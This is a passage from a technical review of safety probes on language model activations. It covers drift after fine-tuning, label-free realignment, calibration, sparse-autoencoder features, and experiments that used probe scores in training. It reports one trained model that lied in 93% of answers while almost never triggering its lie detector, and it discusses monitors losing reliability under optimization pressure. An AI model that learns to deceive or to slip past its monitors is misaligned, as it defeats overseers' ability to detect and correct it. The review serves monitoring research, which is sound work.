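The false-alarm rate nevertheless at least doubled in ten of the comparisons. In another, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell by about 95%, but the detection rate also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

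In most comparisons, the harmless prompts' logits had shifted and stretched or shrunk. Before scoring their second group of updates, Shire and Kim predicted that the change in the logits' mean and standard deviation would account for the new false-alarm rate. It did so to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons. Platt scaling also shifts and stretches logits, so it is a natural repair if harmful prompts' scores change in the same way, though fitting it still requires labels. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of probes that predict vision-language models' errors. That study found that further training mostly shifted the probes' scores and spoiled their calibration but preserved their ranking.

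Detecting the problem is easier than repairing the probabilities. An operator can keep the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and score them again after each update. A check based on the mean and spread of those scores caught 91.8% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 1.9% of those cases. Resetting the threshold on the same stored prompts restored the false-alarm rate, but did not always restore the detection rate. In the worst-affected comparison, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

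The amount of fine-tuning poorly predicted how much calibration was lost. Shire and Kim trained adapters on one Mistral model for 25, 100 and 400 steps. With each of three datasets, the false-alarm rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps. The choice of data mattered more. On a logarithmic scale, the error was more than five times as large after training on safety data as after training on general instructions. The median loss of AUROC in these runs was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA, and Shire and Kim could not explain the difference.

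### Drift or erasure

A fresh probe, trained with labels on the updated model's activations, can show whether a frozen probe failed because of drift or erasure. Let A₀ be the original AUROC, A₁ the frozen probe's AUROC after the update and A₂ the fresh probe's. The share of the loss that the fresh probe recovers is

recovery = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₀ − A₁).

In the 42 comparisons where Duan tried this, the median recovery was 0.981. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75 would return to about 0.848. Erasure may have occurred in some of the 42, but drift was clearly the usual cause.

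Other work suggests that training can make a property easier to read while making old probes obsolete. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new truth probes on successive versions of OLMo-3, a family of open models. These probes made fewer errors on the later, post-trained versions than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Olmo models at different stages of training to detect signs that the model represents its situation as a test, then compared the probes' directions. The direction turned by about 44 degrees between the base model and the later stages in the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 34 degrees in the 32-billion one, but by less than 4 degrees among the later stages. This fits Shire and Kim's results, in which the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that started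 from a base model, but doubled or halved in only three of nine comparisons among mostly later versions. The two groups of comparisons also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so the stage of training may not be the only reason for the difference.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found more extreme drift in small models trained from scratch on template-generated stories. The probes read story details, such as a character's name, from the activations. Frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs, although the information was still fully recoverable.

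In one of the same study's examples of erasure, the training objective pulled activations towards imperfect reconstructions of themselves, and fresh probes then failed too. Ordinary fine-tuning can also erase information that earlier training had made easy to read. Dingeto used extra prediction heads during training to make certain words readable from a 160-million-parameter model's activations. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning without the heads, the AUROC of fresh probes had fallen from 0.98–0.99 to 0.79–0.81, close to the AUROC for a model that never had the heads. Most of the drop came in the first 250 steps. Even a fresh probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that anyone trained the model against probes.

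### Realignment without labels

If the information has only moved, it may be possible to move the activations back to where the old probe expects them. Duan's method, called realignment, works as follows:

1. Collect prompts that will not be used to test the probe. They need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through the old model and the updated one, and save both activations at the probe's layer. This gives pairs (x, x′), where x comes from the old model and x′ from the new one.
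3. Fit a map that predicts x from x′. Duan does not name the fitting method, but a standard choice is to find the matrix A and vector c that minimise Σᵢ ‖Ax′ᵢ + c − xᵢ‖².
4. From then on, run only the updated model, apply the map to each activation and give the result to the old probe.

For a linear probe, the logit becomes

w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b).

Realignment therefore produces a new linear probe, with weights Aᵀw, without new labels. This probe can't do better than the best linear probe on the updated activations, so realignment can't reverse erasure. The same map works for every probe at that layer, but fitting it requires either the old model or a stored set of its activations and the prompts that produced them.

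Duan tested realignment in 216 comparisons. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC to 0.70, a lenient standard that the results far exceeded. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching each prompt's two activations. Duan had also prepared more intensive repairs, including retraining with labels, but no probe needed them.

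Dingeto fitted an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector as in step 3, to about 7,000 pairs. The map restored the probes in all nine cases. These were the three runs with further training and six cases in which the probe came from a model trained with a different random seed. In the cases examined more closely, a pure rotation recovered only about half of what was lost. Recovering the rest required stretching or shearing the activations along about 16 to 64 dimensions.

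All of these results concern how well the probes rank or classify cases, and calibration can still be wrong after realignment. Shire and Kim tested two types of map in 27 comparisons each. Both types preserved AUROC, which had not needed repair. With ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large entries in A, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13.

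One likely reason is that least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict. If a map explains 80% of the variance in the old logits, the mapped logits have 80% of the original variance. This pulls extreme scores towards the average, which changes how many exceed a high threshold even if their order stays nearly the same. So an operator who realigns a probe still has to reset its threshold, or fit a new calibrator if the scores will be used as probabilities.

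Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They describe each text by the angles between its activation and the activations of a few hundred fixed reference texts, called anchors. The angle between activations u and v is

arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ).

Rotating all the activations together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so a probe trained on those angles would be unaffected. After an update, the operator only has to run the anchors through the updated model. These probes kept their performance better than standard probes after updates, but moving them to an entirely different model gave mixed results. Mean AUROC for predicting the correct answers to multiple-choice questions hardly changed on one science dataset (99.4% to 99.2%) but fell from 89.1% to 72.5% on questions about common misconceptions.

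### When the text changes and the model does not

For the medical probes of Mishra and colleagues, a change of writing style was enough to spoil calibration. The researchers had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions in four styles, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and trained the probes only on the textbook style. Averaged over the four models, the results for each style were:

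| Style | AUROC | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient's question | 0.73 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

Ranking and calibration did not deteriorate together. The probes ranked clinical notes worst, but their raw scores were furthest off on colloquial text.

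The two calibrators did about equally well on textbook prose, which suggests that a small calibration sample is not the only reason isotonic regression did so much worse overall. Mishra and colleagues describe fitting both on held-out textbook statements and then applying the same protocol to every style. This could mean that they fitted new calibrators for each style or reused the textbook ones, and the results seem to fit reuse better. Isotonic regression's step function, fitted closely to textbook scores, would work badly on other styles. Platt scaling mainly makes extreme scores more moderate, which helps in any style when half of the statements are correct, as they were here, because scores near 0.5 then match the base rate even if the probe is poor at telling correct statements from incorrect ones.

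One pair of statements about p-values shows the limits of this repair. The probe gave the incorrect statement a score of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still higher for the incorrect statement.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports an even larger failure in a probe that predicts whether an unchanged video-language model has been shown enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on data like its training data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. It classified 14% of the benchmark cases correctly with its old threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen for the benchmark. The probe's scores evidently still ranked the cases usefully, but finding the new threshold required labels.

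A fair comparison of a probe before and after fine-tuning has to use the same texts both times. This is simple for probes that read prompts, as Duan's main ones did. If a probe reads the model's answers, fine-tuning can change both the text and how the model represents it. This may partly explain why, in a small check by Duan, probes on answers lost 0.082 in AUROC, while probes on prompts lost 0.030.

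### A baseline for training against a probe

When a probe performs worse after a model is trained against it, the decline can be attributed to training against the probe only to the extent that it exceeds the decline from comparable training without the probe. If AUROC falls by 0.12 from the original model when the probe's score is part of the training objective, and by 0.09 in a run with the same data and number of steps but without the probe, only 0.03 of the fall can be attributed to training against the probe, and perhaps less, given how much results vary between random seeds.

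Borrowing the baseline from another study would be risky, because the loss depends on the property, the data and the model. It can also be far larger than in Duan's benchmark. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post, highlights a control experiment by the research organisation FAR.AI, in which a model learned a coding task by reinforcement learning with no penalty from a deception detector. The AUROC of off-domain deception probes still fell from 0.991 to 0.376. An AUROC below 0.5 means that, more often than not, the probes ranked an honest case as more deceptive than a deceptive one.

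It is also unclear whether realignment would work on a model trained against a probe. Duan, Dingeto, and Shire and Kim tested it on drift from training or updates that did not target the probe. Such drift affects ordinary prompts too, so a map fitted to ordinary prompts can correct it. Training against a probe might change activations mainly in bad cases. If it left activations on ordinary prompts much as before, the fitted map would correct little, and the bad cases would still get low scores.

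*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies models trained against probes, but it updates the probes instead of realigning the activations. It compares frozen probes with probes that continue training after each change to the model and probes retrained from scratch. Both kinds of refitting need labelled examples of the behaviour on the current model's activations, which realignment doesn't need.

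## What happened when probe scores were used in training

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 used a probe's score in training a model. One used the score to help label examples, another used it to choose examples or add a penalty, and the third used it as the reward. The results ranged from a model that lied in 93% of its answers and almost never triggered its lie detector to probes that ranked cases about as well as before training. None of the studies measured whether scores were still calibrated after training, but the results they reported, such as detection rates and score distributions, allow some conclusions about calibration.

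### A lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave studied a way to save money on labelling in which a lie detector screens every answer and only flagged answers go to careful labellers. These labellers spot lies but cost more than cheap labellers, who prefer lies when they fail to notice them.

The experiment used about 65,000 synthetic conversations, each with some background facts, a question about them and two answers, one true and one that contradicted the facts. Cundy and Gleave trained a logistic-regression detector on 5% of the conversations, using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector's AUROC was 0.993. They then simulated the labellers' choices on the remaining conversations, using a reward of 1 for a true answer, −1 for a lie the detector caught and 2 for a lie it missed.

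These rewards don't make lying profitable in general. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a model whose lies resemble those in the dataset earns on average

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

per lie. This is less than the reward for telling the truth whenever t exceeds one third, and the detectors in the experiment caught at least half of the lies. A model could therefore gain by lying only if its lies were harder to detect than those in the dataset.

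Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

For three of the trained models, Cundy and Gleave plotted the detector's scores on answers to the same 100 prompts:

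| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers | Detector scores on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Similar to those of the dataset's true answers |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the threshold, but many far above those of true answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly raised, although most of the answers were true |

The original model had lied in 22% of its answers, so training made two of the three models more honest.

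The detector read the original model's activations, so changes in the trained model's representations could not affect these scores. The detector failed on the second model because that model wrote different answers.

Many of the second model's lies scored well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would have worked less well for the DPO model, because many of its true answers had raised scores too. A threshold of 0.999 caught about 80% of lies in this experiment, so the one that caught only 57% was probably even higher. A lie could therefore go undetected even when its score, read as a probability, meant it was almost certainly a lie.

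Training changed how likely an unflagged answer was to be a lie. Half of the answers in the labelling data were lies. A detector that catches 57% of them and hardly ever flags a true answer leaves 43 lies unflagged for every 100 true answers, so 30% of its unflagged answers are lies. After training, the detector flagged almost none of the second model's answers, and about 93% of the unflagged ones were lies. For the detector that caught 95% of lies, the same calculation gives about 5% in the labelling data and no more than about 8% after training.

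The detector's sensitivity mattered most under GRPO. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, most GRPO models lied in over 85% of their answers, and the switch from mostly honest to mostly dishonest was abrupt. One likely reason is that a sensitive detector leaves few missed lies in the labelled data, so the reward model has little chance to learn what the detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise labels, training produced dishonest models even with somewhat more sensitive detectors.

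With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector became less sensitive, and it stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration. Under GRPO, the model tries many answers and learns which ones earn a high reward, whereas under DPO it trains on one fixed pair of answers per prompt.

A third factor was the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, in this case one that seldom lied. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed the rate of lying under GRPO towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty had much less effect when the detector caught 90% of lies, and no significant effect under DPO.

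Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the exact sensitivity at which models turn dishonest probably depends on the dataset. They tested only one dataset and used simulated labellers. They found no clear trend with size across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### Toxicity probes in preference training and in the loss

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. Their probes were logistic regressions on the average activation across an answer, each trained on 500 answers that a separate text classifier had labelled as toxic or not. They then used 50 further answers to choose the most accurate cutoff for each probe. They call this step calibration, but it doesn't check the scores against observed frequencies.

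After training the model, the researchers measured the AUROC of three sets of probes on its activations. The training probes had provided the training signal. The held-out probes were also fitted to the original model's activations but were not used to train it. The fresh probes were fitted to the trained model's activations.

Preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO). Two runs used probes on the original model's activations to select the preferred and rejected answers, and a comparison run used a text classifier instead. A separate experiment fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with and without a penalty whose gradient passed through the probe.

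| Training | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

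The original model's answers were toxic 22 to 23% of the time. All three DPO runs reduced this rate. Surprisingly, the run that used no probes damaged the probes most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. In all three runs, however, the model saw only pairs of texts, so any such effect must come from which texts the probes and the classifier chose.

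Labeling errors are another possible explanation. Wehner and Fritz measured AUROC using toxicity labels from the same text classifier that had guided the first run. If training produced answers that the classifier misjudged, the wrong labels would lower every probe's AUROC. The effect would be largest for fresh probes, because they are also trained on those labels, and the fresh probes did have the lowest AUROC.

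Chance could also account for much of the gap. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment with a single random seed and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, and they warn that the results are noisy. If the AUROC of 0.866 comes from a similar number of answers, only about 11 of them were toxic, and the AUROC's standard error is about 0.07.

Compared with fine-tuning without a penalty, the one-probe penalty lowered AUROC by 0.032 for the training probe and by 0.010 for the held-out probes, but raised it by 0.015 for the fresh probes. This suggests a little drift and no erasure. The penalty also achieved little, with a fall from 38% to 35% of answers.

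A stronger penalty did not reliably reduce toxicity. Wehner and Fritz tried penalty weights from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty. This may be because the penalty's gradient almost vanishes once the probe's score is close to zero, even if the model is still toxic.

Wehner and Fritz believe the penalty lowered the probe's scores overall but left toxic and non-toxic answers in much the same order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. If so, the scores lost calibration while AUROC barely changed. But Wehner and Fritz report only AUROC, so the size of the shift is unknown.

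### Hallucination probes as rewards

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reduce false claims in long factual answers. Checking such claims with a large model and web search is expensive, so they did it once, for millions of claims, and trained probes to predict the results. Their training method for Gemma-3-12B-IT works as follows:

1. The model writes a long answer. One monitoring probe finds the factual claims in it, and another estimates the chance that each claim is false.
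2. If the estimate for a claim is at least 0.7, the model gets the claim back and has to maintain, correct or retract it.
3. A reward probe estimates the chance that a correction or retraction is successful. Training uses this estimate as the reward.

During training, all the probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Prasad and colleagues also gave no extra reward for probe scores above 0.95, and gave illegible or vague text zero or negative reward, whatever its score.

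This study is the only one of the three that checked calibration. Before training the model, the researchers confirmed on held-out data that the probes' scores closely matched the observed frequencies. The check mattered because they had counted successful corrections twice as heavily as other outcomes when training one of the reward probes, which tends to inflate scores. For example, when the true chance of success is 50%, the weighted loss is lowest at a score of 67%.

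The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from false claims that the model successfully corrected or retracted. The 58% figure depends on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections, the original model reduced hallucinations by around 30%, so a large part of the benefit did not require training against probes.

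After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the monitoring probes on the trained model's own activations. At the threshold of 0.7, 85% of the flagged claims were false (the precision), and the probes caught 56% of all false claims (the recall). The recall looks low, but their detailed results show that it was not much higher before training. Averaged over three runs, with one attempt at each correction:

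| Model | Corrections inserted? | False claims per answer | Recall | False alarms per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 17.5 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Trained | No | 15.8 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Original | Yes | 13.0 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Trained | Yes | 9.7 | 0.56 | 1.0 |

Training hardly affected the monitor when no corrections were inserted, but recall fell by about 6 percentage points when they were, perhaps because the false claims that remained were harder to catch.

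These figures provide little evidence about the reward probes, which were the probes under optimization pressure. To test those, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 attempts at each correction, applying them to either the original model's activations or the trained model's. With the original model's activations, the chosen attempts resolved 55.5% of the false claims that the monitor had caught, compared with 55.3% with the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the order of the scores does not depend on which model the probes are applied to.

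However, the test could not have revealed much damage. A single attempt by the trained model, with no selection, already resolved about 52% of the claims, so even useless reward probes might have lowered the result by only a few percentage points. The test also does not measure calibration, because choosing the highest-scoring attempt depends only on how the scores rank the attempts. Neither the paper nor its appendices report calibration after training.

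### Why the outcomes differed

A newer study explains what a frozen copy changes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which training can lower a probe's score. Let c be the cost that the probe assigns to a text, and π(text) the probability that the model writes that text. The gradient of the average cost with respect to the model's weights is

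∇E[c] = E[c · ∇log π(text)] + E[∇c].

The first term of the gradient makes texts with a high penalty less likely. The second lowers the penalty on a given text by changing the activations that the probe reads. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the second term is zero, because the trained weights have no effect on the copy. If the probe reads the model being trained but the software blocks the gradient through the score, the second term is left out of each update. In that case, the activations and scores can still change as a side effect of training.

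| Experiment | Activations read during training | Gradient through the probe | Activations read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Original model | No | Original model |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Original model | No | Trained model |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Model in training | Yes | Trained model |
| Prasad and colleagues | Original model | No | Trained model; both for the reward probes |

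The penalty experiment was the only one to use the second term, and it used no other term because the training texts were fixed. This is consistent with the slight drift in the training probe, but the probe lost so little AUROC that a single run is not enough to be sure.

The probe read a frozen copy of the original model in both cases, so freezing alone does not explain why one model learned to lie and the other to correct itself. Exploration does not explain it either, since both models learned from answers they wrote themselves. The difference in incentives may explain more. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the labels gave a lie that the detector missed a higher reward than the truth. The reward for hallucination corrections included no such bonus. A bad correction could receive a high reward only if the probe overrated it, and a good correction could receive just as high a reward.

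Cundy and Gleave's detector was also trained on far less data, about 3,250 labelled examples, compared with about 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions for the reward probes. The additional data probably left the reward probes with fewer errors that training could exploit. The KL penalty is a less likely explanation, because Prasad and colleagues used a light one and reset its reference model during training. No experiment has varied the incentives and the amount of probe data separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

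Fel and colleagues tested the gradient's role more directly by training models not to cheat on tasks. The original probe became much less reliable when the gradient passed through its score, even in runs where cheating declined, but remained largely reliable without that gradient. A separate experiment on harmful answers compared rewards from a frozen copy with rewards from probes that the researchers kept updating during training. The frozen copy produced models that were less harmful, equally useful and easier to monitor.

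These comparisons measure how well the probes separated cases, but the level of the scores can also change, even when training doesn't use the probe's gradient. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a probe to penalize reward and found that its scores averaged 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. For other probes, the shift ranged from zero to 0.32. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.24 is enough to make a calibrated probe badly wrong.

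Scoring with a frozen copy prevents such shifts during training, but an operator loses that protection by later running the probe on the trained model's activations to avoid hosting two models. Even if the operator keeps using the frozen copy, it doesn't protect against changes in what the trained model writes, as Cundy and Gleave's dishonest model shows.

### Held-out and fresh probes as safeguards

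A held-out probe can help show whether training has exploited the quirks of one probe. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes detected the same property, but the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25. If training moved all activations against the direction of the training probe, just far enough to lower its logit by 4, the logit of a held-out probe with weights of the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.25 would fall by only 1. A score of 0.88 would become 0.12 on the training probe and 0.73 on the held-out one.

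Comparing the two probes' average scores would reveal this shift, but comparing their AUROCs would not, because a uniform shift leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A held-out probe also doesn't help if it misses the same cases as the training probe, which is likely when both learned from the same kind of examples. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring for developers who train with lie detectors, but they did not test whether it would have detected their dishonest models.

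*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides a clear case in which a fresh probe succeeds and the old one fails. The researchers trained models against harmfulness probes with the loss

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's logit for a token and a positive z means harmful. For a linear probe with weights w, the gradient of this loss with respect to the activation is w for every token with z above −1. It is the same whether the token belongs to a harmful answer or a harmless one, so training pushes both in the same direction.

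With a frozen probe, scores for both harmful and harmless answers fell until the average harmful answer was on the harmless side of the threshold. The loss reached zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. Harmful and harmless answers remained separable, with newly trained linear probes reaching an AUROC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

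Repeatedly refitting the probe during training made the models less harmful. The refitted probes' directions turned by up to about 90 degrees in these experiments, which shows how far out of date a frozen probe can become. In a separate experiment with lie-detecting probes, repeatedly refitting a single linear probe raised a third model's score on an honesty benchmark from 0.47 to 0.63.

In its main test, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* ran answers from an existing labelled dataset through the trained model. The fresh probes' high AUROC shows that the model still represents harmful and harmless text differently, but a fresh probe might still miss harmful answers that the model writes itself, since these may look different from those in the dataset. For example, the models trained with refitted probes often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones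 or produced garbled text.

A fresh linear probe can also fail even though the information survives. In an image-classification experiment, Fel and colleagues removed linear information about an image's background from one layer and then trained the network further. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC was 0.44 and a fresh linear probe's was 0.59, but nonlinear probes exceeded 0.98. They therefore propose trying a series of less and less restricted readouts: the original probe, a fresh linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and finally a separate model that reads only the input or output. If only the separate model succeeds, that doesn't show that the information survives inside the trained model.

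### What a preserved AUROC leaves open

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a probe's ranking of problems survived reinforcement learning but its probabilities did not, even though the training did not target a probe. The probe predicts whether a problem's answer can be derived, with a positive logit meaning that it can. On one original model, the probe was 99% accurate. After each of ten training runs from that model, the frozen probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but its average logit was +22 to +27 for derivable problems and +2 to +13 for underivable ones. Even a logit of +2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, so the probe would classify a typical underivable problem as derivable with high confidence.

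Probe scores rose in *Honesty Is a Race* but fell in the experiment with frozen harmfulness probes. When harmfulness scores all rise, the probe produces false alarms, which people are likely to notice, but when the scores all fall, it lets harmful answers through without warning.

Even training that works as intended changes the base rate. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, preference training with one probe lowered the share of toxic answers from 23% to 14%. If the probe had been perfectly calibrated before, and only the base rate had changed, a score of 0.50 would now correspond to a 35% probability of toxicity. A safety team might accept this error because it overstates the risk. In Cundy and Gleave's dishonest model, the base rate rose from 22% to 93%, and the error understated the risk.

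Checking a probe's calibration after training requires labels for the trained model's answers, including those the probe did not flag. The check must also use the activations the probe will read in deployment, because scores from a frozen copy of the model can be calibrated even when scores from the trained model are not.

Prasad and colleagues came closest to such a check. They had labels for the claims in the trained model's answers, and the monitoring probe scored each claim it found. Their precision figures provide a weak test of calibration. If a probe is calibrated, the share of flagged claims that are false equals their average score. The threshold for flagging was 0.7, so that share should be between 70% and 100%. Both observed shares, 85% with inserted corrections and 88% without, are in that range. But if the flagged claims scored 0.97 on average, the probe was overconfident by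 9 to 12 percentage points, and if they scored 0.86, it was almost perfectly calibrated at the top of its range.

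## Dictionary features: activation strength is not a probability

Prasad and colleagues could check their probe against observed frequencies because its score was meant to be a probability. A dictionary feature's activation strength can be read as a probability only after someone has compared it with labelled cases, and a later update to the model can make that comparison out of date.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a strength

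A sparse autoencoder (SAE) processes an activation x in four steps:

1. The encoder computes one number for each feature i, aᵢ = wᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of learned weights and c and bᵢ are learned constants.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. Besides ReLU, common rules are JumpReLU, which removes numbers below a learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest. What remains is the feature's strength, fᵢ.
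3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c, where dᵢ is the feature's direction.
4. The remainder, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report its size as unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variation that x̂ fails to reproduce.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the usual training loss for the ReLU version, which in this notation is

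‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ,

where α sets how much sparsity counts. The scale of the strengths is partly arbitrary, because doubling fᵢ and halving dᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. As *ClasSAE* (2026) notes, strengths depend on the reconstruction and on the lengths of the decoder's directions. Fixing those lengths removes the ambiguity, but the strength then measures a distance along a direction, which is still not a probability.

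### Turning a strength into a probability

Estimating a probability from activation strength requires grouping labelled texts by strength and counting how many in each group have the property. A tool described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly groups texts by a feature's highest strength on any token, but it plots the average probability that a text classifier gives each class. The plot therefore shows how the feature relates to the classifier's predictions, not how often those predictions are correct.

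With correct labels instead, the same procedure gives a calibration map. Take an invented feature and 1,000 customer messages, 84 of which are complaints:

| Highest strength in the message | Messages | Complaints | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Above 2, up to 5 | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Above 5 | 10 | 9 | 90% |

A strength of 6 now corresponds to a 90% chance that a message is a complaint, and silence corresponds to a 4% chance. But the feature is silent on 36 of the 84 complaints. These have the same strength as the other 864 silent messages, so no calibrator can separate them, although the encoder's numbers before step 2 might have been higher for some of the complaints.

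The map is valid only for this model and this kind of message. If an update to the model halved every strength, a message at 6 would fall to 3, and the old map would give it 70% instead of 90%. Long documents could also make the map less accurate, because they contain more tokens on which a feature might briefly activate by mistake.

### The name is a second source of error

The calibration map was fitted to complaints, so it estimates the chance of a complaint regardless of the feature's name. The name matters when a user takes it as a description of what the feature detects. A language model often generates these names from the texts on which the feature is most active.

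*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that some generated feature names are wrong. One feature picked out items connected with Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its generated name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. The feature's activation strength could be well calibrated for AI authorship on that dataset but useless on another.

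A feature's name can also be too broad. A feature named for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the prompts were translated into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A map from activation to probability fitted to English text would therefore give a French text about living rooms the low probability it gives when the feature is inactive.

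A feature's readings can differ from a dataset's labels because the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of those labels, and on those sentences the feature did better than an ordinary probe. A calibration check against the original labels would have made the feature look worse than it was.

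### Features and probes on the same task

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained classifiers on small groups of features and compared them with standard methods that use the raw activations. The feature classifiers did better on only 2.2% of 113 datasets. On eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations, they often lost more accuracy than ordinary probes. Dropping features with irrelevant names raised AUROC by 0.024 on one of these tasks and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, so most of the loss probably came from relevant features that did not generalise.

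Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result when detecting harmful intent in prompts. Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A single feature could not fit even the training data. A group of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half the gap. Probes trained on the reconstruction x̂ also did worse than probes trained on x, which suggests that some of the information about intent was already in the reconstruction error. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector had an AUROC of 0.903 when built on features and 0.993 when built on raw activations. These comparisons measure ranking or accuracy, not calibration.

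### How a fixed dictionary can fail

When developers update a model but keep its old dictionary, its feature activation strengths can become inaccurate in several ways. A small example shows which of these affect the reconstruction error. Suppose the model marks complaints by adding a vector to its activations. The dictionary has a "complaint" feature with direction (1, 0, 0), another feature with direction (0, 1, 0), and no feature for the third dimension. The encoder reads each feature's coordinate and sets values below 1 to zero.

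| What the update does | Vector added | "Complaint" feature | Other feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakens the signal until the feature is silent | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Moves complaints to the other feature | (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Splits complaints across both features | (3, 4, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
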